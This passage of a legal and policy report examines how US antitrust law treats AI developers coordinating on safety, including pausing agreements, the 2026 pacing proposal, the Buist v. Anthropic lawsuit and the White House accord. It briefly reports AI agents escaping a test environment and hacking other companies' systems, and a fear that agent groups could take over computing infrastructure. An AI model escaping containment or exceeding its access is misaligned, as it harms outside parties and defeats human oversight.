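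The other leading case concerned lawyers in Washington, D.C. About 100 of them took most of the criminal cases that the city paid private lawyers to handle for poor defendants. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In September 1983, about 90% of these lawyers refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Within ten days, senior officials thought the criminal justice system was about to collapse, and the city soon agreed to pay $35 an hour. The FTC ruled the boycott illegal.

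In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lawyers' boycott was illegal, even though it was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that the boycott got poor defendants better lawyers, and that nothing else would have persuaded the city. An appeals court had wanted the FTC to prove that the lawyers had significant market power, but the justices rejected this requirement because the per se rule also applies to small groups of competitors.

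The lawyers also argued in their defence that they were trying to get a law changed. Companies may campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. But the lawyers had restrained trade to put pressure on the city, and the right to campaign didn't cover that. AI developers can therefore ask Congress together to require a pause, but stopping work together before Congress agrees would be legally risky.

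Developers would try to distinguish their case from the lawyers' by arguing that the lawyers wanted more money, whereas a pause might cost developers a great deal of revenue. The difference is real, and the justices relied on the lawyers' financial aim when they rejected a free-speech defence. But it doesn't overcome *Professional Engineers*, where the society said its aim was safety and still lost. A court might also doubt that a pause would cost developers anything, since they could keep selling their current models while spending less on new ones.

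### Which kinds of pause would be legal?

Felstead's 2025 paper applies this law to Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | Do competitors agree to stop? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, if each company really decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Yes, in a contract with one another | High; a court may apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Arguably; each signs only with the auditor, but promises to stop if another developer's model fails | Uncertain, but lower than for a pausing agreement |
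| Pausing requirements | No, the law makes them stop | None for complying |

A voluntary pause can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. One chief executive might announce that their company will pause if its rivals do, and the rivals might then announce that they will pause too. Each company may say that it acted alone, but a plaintiff would describe the announcements as an offer and an acceptance.

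In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful, safety-minded rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist the rival without the rival's consent, and under the charter the companies would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks such an agreement could be an illegal restriction on output. He adds that the charter's conditions are so vague that the promise may never take effect.

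Companies that used a mutual auditor could argue for the rule of reason, especially if the auditor was independent and the tests left no room for discretion. They might compare the arrangement to the rules of football, without which there would be no game to sell. The comparison is not very convincing because developers already sell AI models without such an arrangement, so the companies would have to show that some future models could not responsibly be sold without one.

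Any pause that companies arrange among themselves has a more basic problem. To trust one another, the companies need clear promises, notice when a model fails, a way to check that everyone has stopped, and some penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be harder to prove but much less likely to hold.

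Even under the rule of reason, companies would have to overcome the precedent set by *Professional Engineers*. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But he doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

The law firm Holland & Knight thinks any safety reason is unlikely to save a pause once a court has classified it as a "naked" restraint, meaning one with no purpose except to restrict competition. It also thinks the form of the agreement matters a great deal. A court would look much more favorably on companies that pay for safety research together but set their own timetables than on companies that agree to slow down.

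For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists in November whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. It published their answers anonymously. Most opposed an antitrust exemption. Several thought courts could handle genuine cooperation under existing law, perhaps with guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

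Another panel member objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, antitrust agencies have no expertise in it, and it could lead to weighing whatever other social goals are popular at the time. That reading of the case seems to be the better one. The more relaxed view, which allows safety to be weighed, works well enough for pooling arrangements, since they often do little harm to competition. It works much less well for a pause, where competitors agree to hold back their products and the court may refuse to count the main benefit, safety.

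Felstead expects most pooling arrangements to survive a legal challenge. Developers can probably test each other's models, report accidents to one another and build models together for use in safety tests. But they might also learn a rival's prices or release dates, which could make them compete less even without an agreement to do so. Just Security describes a harder case, in which several developers agree to restrict similar new models to trusted partners so that foreign companies can't copy them. Each company could do this alone, but a court might treat a joint decision as a restriction on output.

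### Partial protection for research and security

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and given its present name in 1993, reduces the antitrust risk of some cooperation between companies. It covers contracts for joint research, testing and production, and for exchanging research information. Courts must judge these contracts under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can collect only its actual loss instead of three times that amount. Companies that win in court may also recover their legal fees.

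The Act suits a project in which two developers design tests together or measure how well their models resist attack. It protects only companies that make or carry out a contract, and Just Security points out that researchers dealing with an urgent flaw often have no time for one. It also doesn't cover agreements that divide markets or restrict the marketing, distribution or supply of a product, or exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't need. Felstead concludes that the Act probably wouldn't cover a coordinated pause. He suggests that Congress could add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as the process was open, limited in time and subject to review.

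Companies can also ask the government for its opinion of a planned agreement before they act. In a business review, the Justice Department tells them how it would probably respond. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. This resembles advance vetting, except that the companies choose whether to ask.

Two members of the Chamber's panel suggested business review letters for AI safety agreements. One thought the letters would suit the issue well, and the other thought they might help but stressed that replies should be prompt. Just Security says the letters often take months. That may be acceptable for a permanent testing programme, but it's too slow for a warning about an attack already under way. A favourable letter also doesn't prevent a customer or a state from suing.

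General guidance is quicker to use because companies can read it without sending in a request. For example, some companies were reluctant to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had told them it might break antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement saying that antitrust was not, and should not be, a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

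According to Just Security, the statement left enough doubt that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies share information about cyber threats, and help each other deal with them, without violating antitrust law. In Just Security's view, the Act doesn't cover the current risks from AI. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it covers part of the research developers might share, but he would still want Congress to say so. The Act may cover a warning that hackers are using a model to break into hospital networks, which looks like information about a cyber threat, but not a warning that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

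### The missing guidelines

From 2000 until 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, where the two agencies explained how they would analyse such agreements. If a restraint was reasonably necessary to a larger project that made the companies more productive, the agencies would apply the rule of reason, even if that type of restraint might otherwise be illegal per se.

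The guidelines also contained "safety zones", in which the agencies would presume that an agreement was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier developers, because there are so few such developers. The problem is worse for a pause. If three developers stopped while three close competitors carried on, the agreement would do little harm to competition, but it would also do little for safety. A pause works best when every developer with a similar model joins, which leaves no independent efforts.

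The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, they did so mainly because the guidelines were out of date with later court decisions and used methods of analysis that did not account for advances in computer science, business strategy and economics. Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment On Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations* reports that the agencies conceded that parts of the guidelines might still describe the law correctly, but said that as a whole they no longer gave the public reliable guidance.

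Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, voted against withdrawing the guidelines when he was a member of the commission. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into new guidance, with comments due by April 24. In the Justice Department's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, Ferguson blamed the withdrawal on "spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi of the Justice Department said that replacing the guidelines was "key to promoting certainty".

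The FTC listed information sharing, algorithmic pricing and joint licensing among the topics new guidance might cover. It did not list AI safety, but several organisations raised it in their comments. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security.

No replacement guidelines seem to have come out yet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still revising them on July 1, 2026, and in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance. New guidelines may not be very generous to AI developers, since Ferguson has publicly doubted the developers' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Guidelines can indicate what federal officials are likely to challenge, but they can't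 overrule *Professional Engineers*.

### Harm to competition and harm to the public

Antitrust law can therefore block an agreement that makes the public safer, or miss one that puts the public in danger. The two agreements in the previous section show how.

Delaying a model to fix a dangerous flaw left society 50 better off overall. In an antitrust case, a court would count the customers' loss of 150 as harm from reduced competition, but it probably wouldn't count the benefit of 300 to people at risk.

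When the developers agreed to skip a safety test, society lost 200. Whether antitrust law could stop them depends partly on whether customers use the test results to choose a model. If hospitals do, for example, the agreement ends a form of competition, and a court could strike it down. The reasoning in *Professional Engineers* helps the public here because it treats safety as something companies should compete on. But if the test checks whether a model can help terrorists, and customers never ask about it, the companies were not competing on the test, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that dropping it harmed competition.

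An agreement can also increase risk by increasing competition. Suppose two smaller developers pool their computers to train a model as strong as the market leader's, but neither has good enough security to stop criminals from stealing it. Customers gain another supplier and perhaps lower prices, so an antitrust court would have little reason to object. If the companies signed a research contract and notified the agencies, the research act might limit the damages they could face. The act probably wouldn't limit damages for two companies that agreed to hold such a model back.

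The results in this table are predictions, because courts have not yet ruled on agreements of these kinds between AI developers.

| Agreement | Competition | Risk to the public | Likely result under section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about jailbreaks | Changes little | Falls | Lawful |
| Delay a dangerous model together | Falls | Falls | Probably illegal |
| Drop a test that customers care about | Falls | Rises | Probably illegal |
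| Drop a test that customers ignore | Changes little | Rises | Hard to challenge |
| Pool computers to build a strong but poorly secured model | Rises | Rises | Probably lawful |

People would have trouble using antitrust law even after an accident hurt them. Private plaintiffs can recover only for injury to their business or property, and the injury has to come from the loss of competition. Someone who fell ill in an attack that a model made possible would need to sue under some other law.

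The FTC has a second power that might fill part of this gap. The FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, but it also prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and for these the commission doesn't have to prove an agreement or any harm to competition. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
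- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC's unfairness standard is much closer to a test of harm to third parties. Skipping the safety test harms outsiders more than it benefits the companies, and the outsiders can't avoid the danger. The FTC could act against the practice itself, whether the companies agreed on it or each decided alone.

The FTC would still have to prove two difficult points. The first is that the people at risk are "consumers" even if they have never used the product. A federal appeals court gave this view some support in 2009, when it upheld the FTC's case against Accusearch, a company that sold private phone records. The injured people were those whose records it sold, not its customers. The second point is that injury is "likely", which is hard to prove if skipping a test adds only a 1% chance of disaster. In 2016 another appeals court, while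 temporarily suspending an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD, doubted that the word could cover an injury with a low probability. If courts follow that view, the FTC's power is weakest against rare catastrophes, which are the main reason to worry about such agreements.

The ban on deception is easier to apply. If two developers tell the public that they run a test and then secretly agree to drop it, the FTC can act against the false claim. But the companies could satisfy the law by deleting the claim and continue to skip the test.

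State law has similar strengths and weaknesses. State attorneys general can enforce their states' laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. A 2025 California law also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties. If both developers had promised the test in their frameworks, California could penalise each of them for skipping it. But the developers write the frameworks themselves, so they could agree to leave the test out. State antitrust law also makes it more likely that an agreement that protects the public will be blocked, because an attorney general can sue to stop a protective delay that federal officials would have allowed.

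## What happened when AI companies proposed to slow down together in 2026?

Legal writers discussed pacing agreements for several years before any leading developer offered to make one. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of the main American developers publicly supported slowing down together. Some of their customers sued within a week, and by the end of September several of the companies had signed a much milder agreement at the White House. No one with legal authority ever had to decide whether a joint slowdown would make the public safer.

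### From a warning to a proposal

On June 4, Anthropic published an essay about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

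In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the automated development of AI, because competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people had signed by the time Axios covered the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. Even so, the letter was a request to a government, and its signers did not promise competitors anything.

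On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the July incident had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

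Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought current models were so informative that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models under his plan, but they would take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outsiders would check. The plan has three steps:

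1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and reports incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
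3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Only the coordination between companies needs a pacing agreement, because a company can let evaluators in without consulting its rivals, and an understanding between governments is not a private agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult. He thought it would help if the government mediated the discussions, or at least made them possible. Officials would not have to take part, but he wanted them to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", the Los Angeles Times reported.

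A waiver for conversations might not have been enough. Suppose three developers met under such a waiver and agreed that each would train a larger model no more than once a year. The waiver would protect the meeting, but a customer might still be able to sue over the agreement. It's also unclear who could have issued the waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can announce what they don't intend to challenge, but Mondaq points out that an agency cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed.

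Amodei preferred regulation to a private agreement. In a later passage, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he wrote that regulating all US frontier companies would work best because it would also bind the unwilling ones.

### How the other companies replied

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the essay on the day it came out. Altman also said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

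Two days later Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or a new law "to begin the work of providing this confidence" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Business Today, Lehane said the three did not need a waiver to work together on safety. Business Today also cited a report in The Information that they were planning an industry standards body, which Altman reportedly told employees would have to be created without the US government leading the effort.

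It is unclear what OpenAI thought the companies could do without a waiver. Lehane spoke of work on safety and Altman of giving people confidence. Either phrase could refer to comparing safety tests and warning each other about attacks, which the companies could probably do without a waiver, and Amodei may not have disagreed. Either could also cover agreeing on how fast to improve their models, which would have been a large legal risk.

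Accounts also differ on how much protection the companies wanted. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The difference matters greatly to customers, because a broad exemption would prevent them from suing over the slowdown itself, while a narrow waiver would only let the companies talk.

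Amodei's critics suspected that he wanted to protect Anthropic's position. The American Conservative argued that regulation would suit companies that could afford to comply and crush newcomers. It also questioned the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. These ties do not show that METR would go easy on Anthropic, but they are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose the evaluators, particularly if an evaluator's report would decide when every developer could resume work.

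Chinese state media objected for a different reason. Amodei had written that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, and China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. The complaint came from a rival, but the companies in a pacing agreement would in fact write its rules.

### What antitrust officials said

Reuters reported on September 15 that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, had told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that established companies might use both to keep competitors out.

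Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and said anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He also alluded to the 2014 statement that had reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. The department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

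Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, said that existing laws dealt with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the antitrust division, said that AI companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law did not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security.

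All four therefore agreed that the companies could do useful safety work under existing law, even though they were appointed by two very different administrations. But their agreement mostly concerns pooling arrangements. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement dealt with technical information about threats and does not settle whether companies may coordinate their release dates or the pace of development. None of the four is on record saying that a joint slowdown would be lawful. Kanter distinguished legitimate security work from conduct that looks like a cartel, which suggests that he would have doubts about a slowdown.

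Woodward's offer of a meeting was the closest thing to an official procedure. A developer could explain a plan and learn whether the Justice Department was likely to object. But the officials at the meeting would be competition law enforcers, with no mandate to judge whether six months is long enough to fix a dangerous model.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok (SpaceXAI's model) or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paid subscribers across the country, allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman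 Act lawsuit*).

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. In their words, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also trace the coordination to the July letter, whose signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as the Associated Press reported.

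The plaintiffs then use the request for a waiver against the companies. No agency had issued one, and Congress had passed no exemption. They argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

This argument would discourage companies from asking the government first, which is what a regulator should want them to do. A company that discloses its plans to the government and asks permission protects the public more than one that quietly makes an arrangement with its rivals. If the request can later be used as evidence of guilt, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to say nothing. Advance vetting would make it safer to ask, because companies would have to file the agreement before carrying it out.

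The plaintiffs allege that slower progress harms subscribers by reducing the value of a paid subscription, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down alone for safety's sake, and they don't allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. They don't need to allege this, because the Supreme Court held in *Professional Engineers* that a sincere worry about safety was no defence.

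Their case still has several weak points, and the weakest may be the evidence that the companies agreed to anything. An executive can support a rival's essay without promising to do what it proposes. Amodei had written that some of the coordination would need government support, which suggests that he was describing something the companies had not yet done. The executives also addressed much of what they said to the government, and companies are allowed to campaign together for a law. The July letter is poor evidence of a private deal for the same reason.

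Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption and Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies were already working together both help the plaintiffs. But neither of them said what the companies had agreed to. Altman could have been talking about letting in independent evaluators, which OpenAI was free to do on its own. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks even weaker, because Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners in the earlier work.

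The plaintiffs would also have trouble proving a loss. A subscriber who pays, say, $20 a month gets whatever model the company currently offers. To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good that model would have been without the agreement and what the company would have charged for it. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay was published. OpenAI had already slowed down on its own after the July incident. It stopped one type of training and paused work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so subscribers can't blame the September agreement for that delay.

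OpenAI also did not appear to be holding back its products. On September 29 it presented a large set of new ones, including a personal assistant designed to be more capable and independent. These products make it harder to show that customers had already lost something, though they don't prove that training had continued at full speed, because new products can use models trained months earlier. An injunction would be easier to get than damages in this respect, because the plaintiffs would need to show only that the agreement threatened to harm them.

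The companies have said little publicly in response. None of them immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment on September 19. SpaceXAI tried to have the claims against it separated from the rest and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27, as Koenig (2026) reported for Law360. By November 16 the judge had refused to separate the claims, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That was the latest reported ruling at the start of December. The class was still only a proposed one, and the ruling did not address the main question of whether the companies had agreed to slow down.

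The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, is worried about more than subscription prices. He said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. His objection to letting these companies decide is reasonable, but antitrust law has no good way to address it. The court can decide whether subscribers were harmed and can stop an unlawful agreement, but evidence that the companies' safety limits were too weak would not help Rowley's clients prove their case. The case does not represent the people whom a slowdown might save from an attack or an accident, except those who are subscribers, and it represents them only as customers.

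On November 12, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court, asking a judge to freeze the development of advanced AI. They argue that the companies have no realistic way to stop the catastrophes their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Four of these companies are also being sued in another court for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

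### The White House accord

President Trump did not want a slowdown. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and said that whoever won AI would win. But on September 29 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary.

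The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The Hindustan Times noted that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign.

The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to set up:

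1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the whole system.

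A company that did all this well would probably be safer. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, though the four layers don't give the auditor an employee's access. The large omission is a limit on pace, since a company could satisfy every layer while developing its models as fast as it liked.

The accord is also not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. If a company hired an undemanding auditor, the other signatories could complain but not make it hire a better one. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

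The people involved disagreed about its importance. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as evidence that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both may be right, since the companies could have taken on some responsibility but not enough.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could matter more to third parties than the four layers do. The companies might decide, for example, that every responsible developer should pay for an audit that costs $20 million a year. Google would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up might not survive it if large customers began to insist on the audit. The standard might still be worth having, because it could prevent accidents. Under the accord, the companies at the meeting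 would themselves weigh the benefit to the public against the harm to the start-up.

Trump's signature would not protect the companies if a customer, a rival or a state sued over a standard that came out of the meetings. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he had not yet named its members or explained what powers it would have.

### Nobody to ask

Suppose that in September the four companies had written a proper one-year pacing agreement, under which none of them would start training a larger model until an outside evaluator had finished testing its previous one. Suppose they had then looked for an official who could approve it, refuse it or demand changes.

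| Who they could have asked | What the answer could have done | What it could not have done |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department or FTC | Indicated whether the agency was likely to sue | Approved the agreement as good for safety, or stopped customers and states from suing |
| The president | Given political support, as with the accord | Made the agreement lawful or enforceable |
| Congress | Changed the law for this agreement or for all of them | Given a quick decision on each new agreement |

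They could not have asked a federal court for advice at all, because such courts decide actual disputes.

An authority with disapproval power could have given a more useful answer. It might have allowed the agreement on condition that the companies published the evaluator's criteria, kept prices out of their discussions and let new developers join on equal terms. It might have blocked the agreement if the tests were so easy that it would delay products without making them safer. The companies could have relied on the decision if the law also protected approved agreements from private suits.

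Such an authority could also have made things worse. In September 2026, its head might well have been appointed by a president who thought the danger was a hoax and wanted to win a race. That official could have refused a good agreement on the first day, leaving the companies with less freedom than they had without the authority. The episode shows a gap in the law, but it's weaker evidence that a new power would have filled it well.

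Outsiders still don't know whether the companies made any agreement about the pace of AI development. If companies had to file such agreements, at least a regulator would know, and could act if they had concealed one.

### The cryptography statement

In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

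The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those they sell, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

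The two companies described what they were both doing but didn't say whether they had promised each other to do it. If they had, their agreement would affect an unusually large number of third parties, because almost everyone who uses a bank, a hospital or a messaging service depends on cryptography. Very few of those people could judge whether the companies had chosen the right amount of secrecy.

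Publishing the method could help attackers before anyone replaces the vulnerable systems. But keeping it secret means that a hospital's security staff can't tell which of their systems are most exposed, and independent cryptographers can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat. The new safeguards may also get in the way of customers who test cryptography for legitimate reasons.

The companies are better placed than most of these outsiders. They know what they found, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Everyone else has to rely on more general advice. That week the US National Security Agency urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same move, as ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů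 AI* reported.

The companies did not propose to stop looking for weaknesses. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Her argument is fair, and it suggests that restricting the results does less harm than pausing the research would. It also means the secrecy can protect the public only for a limited time, since someone else may find the same weaknesses.

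Government officials were much more involved in this than in the September proposal. They learned of the danger early and discussed the disclosure with the companies on security grounds, which no antitrust official could have done. They may have insisted on changes. But the consultation was private, and the companies did not say whether the government could have overruled them, how it had weighed the interests of people who took no part in the talks, or when the restrictions would end.

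## Have industry agreements made in the public's name harmed or helped the public before?

Competitors in older industries have also made agreements that they said would serve the public, and some are old enough that we can see their effects. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe left useful records of five. Carmakers on both continents cooperated on cleaner exhaust, and the authorities accused them of using that cooperation to hold it back. Washing-machine makers agreed to stop selling their worst machines, Dutch power companies agreed to close their worst plants, and Dutch supermarkets agreed to stop selling their worst chicken. The European Commission approved the washing-machine agreement, while the Dutch competition authority objected to the other two.

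Five cases can't show how often such agreements go wrong, because agreements that work well and upset nobody rarely come before an authority.

### Carmakers who moved at the same speed

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their patents on devices that reduce air pollution from cars. This could benefit the public by letting every company use one company's invention. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department accused them of conspiring to end competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outside inventors, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970).

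According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the government alleged that the carmakers finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

The carmakers had a plausible motive for delay. The devices cost car buyers up to $50 each and did little for the person driving. If one carmaker had installed them early, regulators would have known it was possible and could have required the others to do the same. Delay would have harmed people who breathed the smog, whether or not they owned a car.

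No court decided whether the carmakers had delayed anything. A grand jury investigated for 18 months and indicted nobody. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order that the parties agree on, and the carmakers admitted no liability. New York, Los Angeles County and many others asked to join the case, mostly because they wanted triple damages. The judge refused because they hoped to block the settlement and force a trial.

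The outsiders' own lawsuits also failed. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), an appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and others over the alleged 16-year conspiracy, and the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The public got a promise about the carmakers' future behaviour but no compensation, and it never learned whether cars could have been cleaner sooner.

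Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) records that the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. This made it harder for the companies to delay together, but it could also have stopped one from helping another fix a real technical problem. In 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew the decree. The court approved the deal, then withdrew its approval because the two sides had skipped a legally required procedure, and it entered a modified judgment a year later.

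The evidence against the German carmakers is much stronger, because they admitted colluding. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust, but cleaner exhaust takes more fluid, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about this system, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* reports that between 2009 and 2014 they colluded to avoid competing on how well it cleaned the exhaust.

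The German carmakers could keep to this agreement without breaking any emission limit, because it concerned cleaning emissions beyond what the law required. Margrethe Vestager, then head of EU competition policy, said they had the technology to do better than the law demanded but avoided competing on it. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported that buyers lost the chance to choose a less polluting car. People who lived near busy roads, who had no choice in the matter, also lost out.

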